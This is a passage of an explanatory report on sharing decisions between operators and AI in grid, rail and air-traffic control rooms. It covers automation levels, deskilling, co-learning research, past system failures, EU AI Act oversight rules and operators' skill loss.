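# Adjustable autonomy and co-learning in control rooms: how operators and AI share decisions, and what happens to operators' skill

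## What control room operators do and how AI enters their work

In a control room, trained operators monitor a network, such as a power grid, a railway or an airspace, in real time and make or approve the decisions that control it. Software has long given them measurements, alarms and simulations. AI systems now also propose decisions and, in some designs, carry them out. Two approaches to sharing this work are adjustable autonomy, in which the share of decisions the AI makes alone can change during operation, and co-learning, in which the operator and the AI each improve by working with the other. Both are relevant to an old problem with automation, which is that people who hand a task to a machine may lose the ability to do it but still have to do it when the machine fails.

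### Three jobs

One of a grid operator's main tasks is to relieve congestion. Current heats a power line, the metal expands, and if the line grows too hot, protection equipment disconnects it. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and operators also use thresholds that apply for short periods. Voltage and stability also limit how much power the grid can transfer. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, count a grid as congested if it breaches these limits with every element in service or would breach them after an outage, typically of one element. Engineers call the requirement to withstand the loss of one element the N−1 rule, where N is the full set of elements. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 60 megawatts each. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, the other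 must carry 120 megawatts, so the operator has to act before either line fails.

Operators have several remedies. Switching inside a substation changes which lines connect to each other, and so how power divides among the available paths. Redispatch means ordering one power station to produce less and another to produce more. Operators can also draw on batteries, curtail wind and solar output or, in the worst case, cut off some consumers. Switching can avoid the higher cost of redispatch, but the number of possible actions is very large. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, put the number at more than 65,000 discrete actions in Grid2Op, a grid simulator that researchers use to train and test AI.

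Each remedy also has a latest time to decide, which is the deadline for its effect minus the time it takes to work. If a line will disconnect at 14:20 and a power station takes 15 minutes to reduce its output, the operator must give the order by 14:05. A switching action that takes two minutes can wait until 14:18. Operators plan preventive actions hours ahead for problems they can foresee and keep a fast remedy in reserve for others.

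Grid engineers mostly search for remedies by hand. They think of one, simulate it and, if the result is unsatisfactory, try another. They use their experience to judge which remedies are worth simulating, and an AI assistant that suggests remedies partly replaces that judgement.

A train dispatcher keeps traffic moving when the timetable breaks down. Dispatchers work in operation centres, each responsible for a region. The Swiss network has more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and it carried about 1.32 million passengers a day in 2023. If an express is running eight minutes late and catching up with a freight train, the dispatcher can hold the freight train in a siding, send the express by another route, slow it down or change its platform at the next station. Every option moves the delay somewhere else. A freight train that waits now may miss its place at a busy junction an hour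 later, and the effects of such local decisions can spread through the whole network. Dispatchers may have only minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, but a few hours when there is a temporary obstruction.

An air traffic supervisor decides how to divide the airspace. Each controller looks after a region called a sector, and the number of aircraft controllers can safely monitor limits how much traffic the airspace can take. The supervisor splits a sector horizontally, vertically or both when traffic builds up, so that more controllers share the load, and merges sectors when traffic thins out, which frees staff. The supervisor makes some of these decisions one to two hours ahead, for instance when the military has announced it will close part of the airspace, and others within minutes, because a controller falls ill or a neighbouring sector overloads. The information the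 supervisor needs is scattered across several platforms, and Mussi, Metelli and colleagues found no integrated tool that supports the decision.

All three jobs involve many possible actions, uncertain forecasts and hard deadlines, but the consequences of a bad decision differ. A wrong switching action can contribute to a cascade of line failures and a blackout, and merging sectors at the wrong time can overload a controller. In railways, the signalling system keeps trains apart whatever the dispatcher or the AI decides, so a poor rescheduling decision causes delays but doesn't endanger lives. It is therefore safer to experiment with more automation on a railway than on a grid.

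Grid operators have used expert systems, a form of AI that applies rules written down by specialists, since at least the 1990s. The Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System monitors traffic and offers routing options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. Most of the newer work takes place in simulators and uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

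### Supervisory control and levels of automation

In manual control a person watches the process and makes each adjustment, whereas in supervisory control a machine makes the adjustments while the person sets its goals, monitors its performance and intervenes if something goes wrong. Much of modern industry uses supervisory control, but the term covers a wide range of arrangements, and a designer needs to know exactly which parts of a task the machine has taken over.

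In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation, from none to complete. For example, an alert on the prototype interface that Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe shows that line 7 is carrying too much current, and the software recommends either a different switching arrangement at substation 5 or a cut of 3 megawatts at generator 2.

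| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator looks up the measurements for line 7 | Software collects measurements from the whole grid and highlights line 7 |
| Analysing it | The operator simulates how the load will develop | Software forecasts the load and raises an alert before the limit is reached |
| Deciding | The operator thinks of possible remedies and picks one | The AI compares the two remedies and selects the switching action |
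| Acting | The operator sends the command to substation 5 | The AI sends the command |

There are many levels between the two columns. At the deciding stage, software may list every remedy, narrow the list to a few or recommend a single one. It may then wait for approval, which is called management by consent, or act unless the operator objects in time. The level can also differ from stage to stage. For example, a grid control room can have highly automated measurement but leave nearly all decisions to people.

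The effects of automation depend on which stage of a task the machine takes over. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people controlling a changing task performed best when the machine carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what comes next), but raised performance only slightly. A grid company can't decide which stage to automate from a laboratory task alone, but the experiment shows that a design can perform best in normal operation and worst in a failure, the pattern that worried Lisanne Bainbridge.

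### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied how people control industrial processes, drew mainly on process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, makes the more general point that removing operators from a system does not remove human error. Designers also cannot automate everything, so operators are left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. In practice, operators must check that the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone who can.

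Operators need skill to take over control, and that skill fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, whereas a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

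Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall best what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, including what they expect to happen and what they plan to do about it. It takes time to form, and someone who must take over from a machine at once does not have that time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture.

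Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a written log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

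Bainbridge argued that an operator who monitors an automated system has been given "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculations in real time and can at most judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

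Automation also makes the operator's job boring while leaving it very responsible, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

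The point about manual dexterity applies least to network control rooms, since a grid operator or a dispatcher does not steer by hand. The point about knowledge and awareness of the system's current state applies well, because finding a switching action or a new train path depends almost entirely on judgement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence for any supervisory role: unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

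The "impossible task" is the step most open to dispute. It depends on the computer having complete information and fully specified criteria. A dispatcher may have information that the rescheduling software lacks, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues give as a reason for having people validate the AI's proposals. In such cases a human check can be useful, if the person still has the skill to make it.

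### Deskilling, the out-of-the-loop problem and skills never acquired

Bainbridge's argument includes three ways an operator can be unready, and people often call all three "deskilling". In this report, deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Bainbridge used the word somewhat differently, for a job that automation had reduced to monitoring. A job can change in this way well before the operator loses any skill, and researchers have to measure whether operators do lose skills, and which ones.

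The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when operators take over more slowly or less effectively after a period of only watching automation, even though their skills are intact. For example, a grid engineer may still practise switching every week, but for the past three hours the AI has managed the grid alone and rearranged four substations. When the AI stops, the engineer knows how to relieve an overload but does not know what state the grid is in.

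A recruit who joined after the AI arrived and has only ever approved its proposals may have neither problem and still be unable to help, because they never developed the skill. Bainbridge worried that the automation of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This lack of skill can stay hidden for years because experienced staff cover for it until they retire.

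The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Regular practice can maintain a skill that would otherwise fade, but it does little for an engineer who lacks a current picture of the grid and needs a good display and some time. The recruit still has to learn the task. Giving operators time to study the situation helps to tell the cases apart. If they then do well, they were out of the loop, and if they still do badly, they lack the skill, though only their earlier record can show whether they ever had it.

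### Adjustable autonomy and co-learning

Adjustable autonomy lets the level of automation change during operation, so the designer does not have to choose one level for all conditions. For example, the AI might switch lines at substation 5 on its own on a quiet night but need the operator's consent during a storm. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level, for example when it detects that too many alarms are waiting. In adaptable automation, the operator changes it, for example by handing routine switching to the AI before turning to a difficult fault.

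The idea of adaptive automation goes back at least to the 1970s. Bainbridge reports an experiment by Chu and Rouse, published in 1979, in which a computer took over decisions after one task was waiting if the person was controlling manually, or after three if an autopilot was flying. Counting waiting tasks is a crude measure of workload, but better ones have been hard to find. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) covers the history of adaptive automation and methods for classifying the operator's state, on which many adaptive systems depend.

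Operators were changing the division of work themselves even earlier. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that people let the computer handle most of the assignments when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Chu and Rouse's system did the reverse. Sinaiko's is a single observation, quoted by Bainbridge, but it suggests that an adaptive system may take work away when operators most want to keep it.

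Co-learning is meant to improve both the operator and the AI, whereas adjustable autonomy only moves decisions between them. Both must learn, so the term excludes machine learning from operators' decisions if the operators learn nothing, as well as training simulators that never change. The position paper by Mussi, Losapio and colleagues traces the background to work in the 1990s on automated systems as members of human teams. For the concept itself, it relies chiefly on *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-Learning*, a 2019 paper by van den Bosch and colleagues.

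Van den Bosch and colleagues proposed that the AI should maintain and keep refining six models, which cover the shared vocabulary, the team's rules, the task, the AI's own abilities and limits, the human partner's goals and capabilities, and communication. In a grid control room, such an AI would have a record of what it cannot handle and some estimate of what the operator already understands about line 7. The proposal lists requirements but does not explain how to build the models, as the position paper acknowledged in 2024. The paper added that many studies of people working with "AI" teammates had used systems that did not learn, or a hidden human posing as the machine.

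### AI4REALNET

Much of the research on co-learning in control rooms comes from one European project, AI4REALNET ("AI for REAL-world NetWork operation"). It runs from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2027, according to the University of Kassel, a partner. The consortium includes universities, research institutes and companies that run networks, among them the French and Dutch grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air traffic service NAV. The project aims to develop trustworthy methods of AI decision-making for electricity, railways and air traffic, and to speed up their testing in open-source simulators, according to *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, its description in the European Union's research database, CORDIS.

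CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, sets out three modes of control:

- **Full human control.** The AI assists, and a person makes every decision. In one of the project's six use cases, an assistant analyses the state of trains and tracks and recommends options to a dispatcher.
- **Co-learning.** People and AI work on decisions together and learn from each other. An air traffic supervisor might push a proposed split of a sector in a better direction, and the AI would learn from the correction.
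- **Full AI-based control.** The AI detects problems, decides and acts under human supervision. In the automated version of train rescheduling, a supervisor reviews the results, adjusts settings such as the priority of different trains and judges when the system needs retraining.

The third mode puts the supervisor in much the position Bainbridge described. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues in the consortium acknowledge that vigilance drops quickly in a passive supervisory role and that people lose skills they do not use for long periods. They suggest that the person should act as a "director" who instructs one or more AI agents. They argue that this would keep people engaged, but they report no trial of it.

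Co-learning has moved from concept to software since 2024. The CORDIS report lists adjustable autonomy as one component of co-learning, along with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their decisions, and an interactive method for designing airspace sectors. In a February 2026 presentation, AI4REALNET (2026) listed co-learning among the AI agents on its AINETUS platform, which connects an operator's interface to the Grid2Op simulator. These are research tools, and in a 2025 article Mussi, Metelli and colleagues still described real-world examples of co-learning systems as limited.

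The position paper, the 2025 article and the conceptual framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues all come from this consortium, and several people contributed to all three. The use cases are more likely to reflect real work because network companies are involved. But the claims these publications share about the benefits of co-learning represent one group's position, and researchers outside the project or trials with operators would need to confirm them.

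## Deciding whether a person is still needed

People usually give five reasons for keeping an operator: the AI may not handle unfamiliar events, the operator knows things the AI does not, someone must take over when the AI fails, someone must be accountable, and the law requires it. Only some of these reasons justify keeping a person at the desk to approve decisions; the others justify only an engineer on call, a repair crew or good records. A company also has to consider each function separately, because a control room may need people for emergency redispatch but not for forecasting demand.

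### Unfamiliar events and missing information

An AI that learned from past or simulated operation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or act erratically when conditions differ from anything in its training. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that infrastructure is bound to produce such conditions, because electricity, communications and other networks depend on each other and a small fault in one can spread to the rest. They expect these surprises to continue however advanced AI becomes, because there are risks nobody has imagined.

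Sharma and Pursiainen report no experiment. Their argument supports keeping an operator only if the operator would do better than the AI in the same situation, and they accept that stress, information overload and bias make people's decisions worse in a crisis. If no simulator included an event, the operators on shift may not have seen it either.

People seem to be better at understanding new situations and weighing aims that nobody wrote into the software. Suppose a forest fire approaches two high-voltage lines and the fire service phones to ask the grid company to switch both off. The AI may have trained on the loss of both lines, but not on weighing firefighters' safety against a hospital's power supply. An operator understands the request at once, even if it is hard to decide what to do.

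The phone call is also an example of information that never reaches the AI. Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues give another in *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*. An AI proposes the most efficient way to keep two aircraft apart, but the controller chooses a wider manoeuvre because of turbulence that the model leaves out or military activity in the next sector. They offer this as an illustration and did not observe it in a control centre, but it is plausible.

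A company may need an operator who knows things the AI doesn't, but this need can end if the AI gets the same information. For example, if the military books its airspace electronically, the company can connect the booking system to the AI. The company can find out how often such a link would help by reviewing a few months of proposals that operators rejected. If most rejections relied on data already held in another system, a data link may be enough to replace the operator. The operator will be harder to replace if the rejections relied on conversations or local knowledge, although AI systems can now process speech and free text too.

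### The case for full automation

Some decisions must be made faster than people can make them. For example, protection equipment already disconnects overloaded lines automatically. Sharma and Pursiainen generally oppose full automation, but they accept it for balancing load within milliseconds and for stopping cascading electrical failures, provided that the design guarantees safety. For slower decisions, whether speed matters depends on the deadline for deciding. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand a proposal and the action must start within four, the operator can only approve it blindly or let the deadline pass. If the action can wait an hour, speed is no reason to remove the operator.

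Machines are also consistent. Two dispatchers may settle the same conflict between an express and a freight train differently, and one dispatcher may settle it differently at the end of a night shift. Software applies the same criteria each time, so it also repeats its mistakes, and a fault in the AI can affect every region that uses it.

Staff shortages are a more practical argument for automation. In August 2013 Deutsche Bahn cancelled or diverted many trains at the main station in Mainz because too many of its signallers were ill or on holiday, although the trains and tracks were in working order. But automation only helps with shortages if each shift needs fewer qualified people, which is not the case if the system still needs an expert supervisor at every desk.

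AI has also improved so quickly that any argument based on its weaknesses should say when they were observed. By late 2026, AI systems could do mathematical and programming work that had been beyond them two years before. In both fields a program can often check an answer, so the AI can make many attempts and keep the ones that work. The search for a switching action is similar, because a simulator can check whether the action relieves the overload. A grid company should therefore expect AI to overtake its engineers at this search, if it has not already. It is less clear that AI will improve as quickly at noticing when the simulator misrepresents the grid. Success in other fields is a good reason to retest a control function every year, but it does not show that AI can perform that function.

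The case for full automation is strongest where something else guarantees safety, as railway signalling does for train rescheduling. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that describes the same approach more generally, with conventional safety functions placed around AI-controlled equipment.

Power grids also have protection equipment, but it protects less than railway signalling, which guards against collisions across the whole network. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects only that line, and its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. This argument for full automation therefore applies only partly to power grids.

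### Whether people improve the AI's decisions

Many proposals for shared control assume that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

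On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results.

The average combines two opposite patterns. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better than it at the task. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people 55% and the two together 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

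Most of the experiments involved decisions, such as classifying images, forecasting demand or making a diagnosis. About a tenth of the comparisons involved creating something, such as a text, and the combinations did significantly better in those than in the decision tasks.

Later trials in medicine fit the pattern fairly well. In a randomised trial with 50 doctors that Goh, Gallo and colleagues published in October 2024, doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. In 2025 the same group reported a trial with 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points more than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

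These results matter for control rooms because an operator who reviews an AI's proposals is doing a decision task, and the combinations did worse on decision tasks. If the AI finds better switching actions than the engineers do, management by consent may make the average decision worse. The company can measure this in a simulator. Suppose the AI alone relieves 97 overloads in 100, the engineers alone 85, and the engineers with the AI 93. Requiring approval would then leave four more overloads in every hundred unrelieved than letting the AI act alone.

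Those four may still be worth accepting. The meta-analysis compares average performance, whereas a grid company worries most about the rare decision that starts a blackout, and a person who makes many ordinary decisions slightly worse could still catch that one. The experiments also measured performance only while the AI was working, so they did not measure the benefit of having someone who can take over when it stops. Most of them used short, separate tasks, whereas an operator follows one network through a whole shift and can simulate a proposal before accepting it. The findings are therefore evidence against having a person approve every decision by default, but they do not establish whether the control room needs operators.

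### Two failures and what people did about them

The argument for keeping a person as a fallback rests on what happens when a machine stops, which two well-documented events show in detail. In both, a control room lost a system it relied on, though neither was an AI failure.

On 28 August 2023 the UK's air traffic company, NATS, lost the system that turns airlines' flight plans into the data controllers see at their workstations. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (UK Civil Aviation Authority, 2024) traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software was looking for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and found one with the code DVL, for Deauville in France. It checked the code against the airline's original plan, where DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace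 long before it entered. The software shut down, as designed, to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same flight plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

In a busy hour the system processed about 800 flight plans, while staff could process about 60 by hand. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter complete plans.

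The controllers' system held enough data for the next four hours. Those data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, route or height, so staff used most of their manual capacity to update flights already in the air. NATS told the panel that it would have had to restrict traffic after about two hours even with more stored data, because by then the changes would come faster than staff could type them in.

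Traffic limits kept the situation safe. The UK accepted 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. NATS began to ease the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last of them at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result of the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

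In this case, people kept operations safe but worked at less than a tenth of the normal rate. NATS estimated that processing 80% of the normal volume by hand during the seven busiest months would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year. The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of those extra staff, so they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened more often than that. NATS also expected manual processing to bring more typing errors, and therefore more risk. The panel agreed that a full manual backup was not justified, but asked NATS to look for ways to keep more capacity during a failure.

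The failure ended when engineers, not controllers, found the cause. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who knew the system in detail was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. The flight plan that had caused the shutdown was still first in the queue, so the system stopped again each time engineers reconnected it. The team did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that its engineers then found a solution within 30 minutes. A company that relies on an AI may benefit more from quick access to someone who understands how the AI connects to everything else than from several extra operators. A second copy of the same AI is a poor backup because it can fail on the same input, as the second flight-plan system did.

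In the attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015, by contrast, people restored most of the service themselves. Attackers used stolen staff credentials to take over the remote-control software of three distribution companies, which deliver electricity from the high-voltage grid to customers. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also erased computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about three to six hours. Two months later the companies were still working with restricted remote control.

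The control room operators could do little during the attack, and some watched the attackers move the cursor on their screens and open the breakers. Recovery depended on switches that still worked by hand and on field crews who could reach them and knew what to do. A company could lose this fallback by removing the manual controls or cutting the field crews, even if it kept its control room fully staffed.

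The 2015 recovery in Ukraine also provides only limited evidence about AI, because the crews knew they had to close the breakers that the attackers had opened. An engineer who loses an AI assistant during congestion first has to work out which breakers to open or close, and the recovery did not test that ability.

### Accountability

When a decision goes wrong, regulators, courts and customers want to know who made it and why. Naming the operator who approved the action is a poor answer if that operator had 30 seconds and no way to check the AI's reasoning. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

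Accountability also requires records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI had used, what actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. If it is right, putting an operator next to the AI would not solve the problem, because the operator could not reconstruct what the AI had done or why either.

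Having many people involved does not guarantee that one of them is responsible. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel found that NATS made decisions jointly during the 2023 incident, with no single person accountable for the whole response, and listed this among the factors that delayed the repair. A company can make a named manager responsible for an automated function, with the power to switch it off and complete records of what it did, and that manager does not have to sit in the control room. Accountability is therefore a weaker reason for keeping an operator on shift than it first appears.

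### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text that the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, the people in charge must be able to:

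- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it, with a button or a similar procedure, in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action in a control room. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for systems that identify individuals remotely from biometric data such as faces. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as allowing fully automated operation, provided that competent people with training and authority can oversee the system. An AI that switches lines by itself could comply if an operator could understand what it was doing and stop it. But stopping the AI is of little use if the grid is then unsafe, so the company needs a fallback in any case.

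All this applies only if the system is high-risk. For infrastructure, the Act covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission published its interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the draft as saying that a system must meet three conditions. Its provider must intend it as a safety component, it must be used in one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the company using it must be designated by its government as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

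It is hard to decide what counts as a safety component. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exclude most assistants for grid operators. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because the operator decides what to do and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. Systems that forecast grid imbalance are not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that their errors can affect grid stability.

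Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution and grid stability, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. Lawyers also describe the draft in different ways. McCann FitzGerald regard the definition of a safety component as narrow, but according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system with no safety purpose can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. Cuatrecasas note that a human role does not keep a system out of the high-risk class, since only its intended purpose matters.

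An AI that carries out switching itself does not match any of the Commission's examples. It prevents physical damage to lines, which suggests that it is a safety component, although a company could argue that the protection equipment does this independently. A company planning such a system would be wise to design for Article 14 from the start, because a way to oversee and stop the AI would be harder to add later.

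These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as electricity supply now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one. The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, so the law firm Abreu Advogados advises companies to recheck earlier classifications.

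According to McCann FitzGerald, the rules do not apply to a system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. If an AI keeps learning from operators, it could be unclear when a change becomes significant.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure uses includes road traffic but not rail or aviation, so a train-dispatching AI would be high-risk only as part of a regulated product. Even then, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply Article 14's human oversight requirements directly to rail and aviation products. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes the technical rules for those sectors.

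Older rules can require more than the AI Act does. In North America, the reliability standard PER-003 requires grid companies to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. A company could automate much of the work, but it could not leave those positions unstaffed unless the standard changed.

### Official guidance and the New York inquiry

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, check whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways for systems to fail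 safely.

The agencies are more definite than the AI Act about the role of people. They want people to remain responsible for safety decisions and advise against letting large language models make them. They also want companies to be able to return to conventional or manual control if the AI fails, and warn that staff may lose the skills this requires. The guidance is voluntary and based on expert judgement about risk rather than on trials of control rooms with and without operators.

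Regulators know little about how much AI utilities already use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened what *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes as an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities. Passages from the order in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* show that it is an inquiry that has not yet produced findings. The utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. After that, they must report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

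The order defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. The commission worries about invented output, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", among other things. The uses it already knew of were mostly some way from real-time control. They included predicting outages, finding grid capacity for large new customers and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines. The inventories could show whether AI has moved closer to real-time control, but somebody has to examine each use to find out whether a utility could manage without it.

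### What happens in the first hour without the AI

A company can examine a function by imagining that its AI stops at the worst plausible moment and following the next hour. It should write down who would notice and how, what would continue without anyone acting, which decision would have to be made first, and whether the people present could work as fast as the network needs. It should assume that a backup running the same software would fail too.

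Suppose an AI relieves 12 overloads an hour on a stormy evening, and two engineers are on shift. Without it, if an engineer needs 15 minutes to find and simulate each remedy by hand, the two can deal with eight overloads an hour and will miss four. The company can put a third engineer on shift, prepare a cruder remedy that takes less thought, such as cutting wind output by a fixed amount, or load the lines less heavily before a storm so that fewer overloads occur. In each case it needs people in the room, because the first deadline may arrive within minutes.

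Train rescheduling, by contrast, may not need a dispatcher on shift. If the AI stops, the signalling still keeps trains apart, and trains can follow the last plan until it no longer fits. Delays then build up, but they would not be disastrous even if a dispatcher took 40 minutes to arrive. If the railway can accept such delays a few times a year, it could keep a dispatcher on call instead.

An hour-long test is too short for some functions. When flight-plan processing failed in 2023, the first hour would have looked manageable because the controllers' system still held data, and the serious restrictions came later. The company should therefore continue the test until the stored data go out of date or the backlog stops growing. It should also consider how long a repair would take, since an operator who can manage the network for one hour may not be able to do so for seven.

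The function does not need an operator as a fallback if the network stays safe and the loss of service is tolerable when nobody acts. The company can then decide whether to keep an operator based on the quality of the decisions and the law. But if someone must act to keep the network safe, the company needs that person on every shift, even if the AI makes better decisions on every ordinary day. The calculation for the stormy evening also assumes that an engineer can still find a remedy in 15 minutes after years in which the AI has found nearly all of them. The company should time its engineers before relying on that figure.

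## Finding out which skills are at risk

A fallback plan that gives an engineer 15 minutes to find a remedy works only if the engineer can still find one. Some skills last for years with little use, while others seem to fade within weeks. Before a company introduces an AI, it should work out which skills its fallback plan requires and how often operators will still use each one.

### How operators lose skill

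The simplest cause of skill loss is disuse. Bainbridge argued that it could turn an expert back into a beginner, and long experience seems to give only limited protection. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation intensively, kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to their fleets, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

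Operators can also keep practising but on too narrow a range of cases. Suppose the AI handles every overload except those around three awkward substations. The operators stay quick at those three, and a count of their manual interventions looks adequate, but they would be slow to handle overloads anywhere else.

A third cause is missing feedback. If an AI corrects a poor decision before it takes effect, the operator never sees what the decision would have led to. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in shared control, where a machine blends its steering with a learner's. Learners may credit themselves with a good result that the machine produced. In driving-simulator experiments with 60 people, assistance designed to help them learn raised their unaided skill by up to seven times as much as ordinary blending did. A dispatcher has more time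 than a driver to see who decided what, but can do so only if the software shows it.

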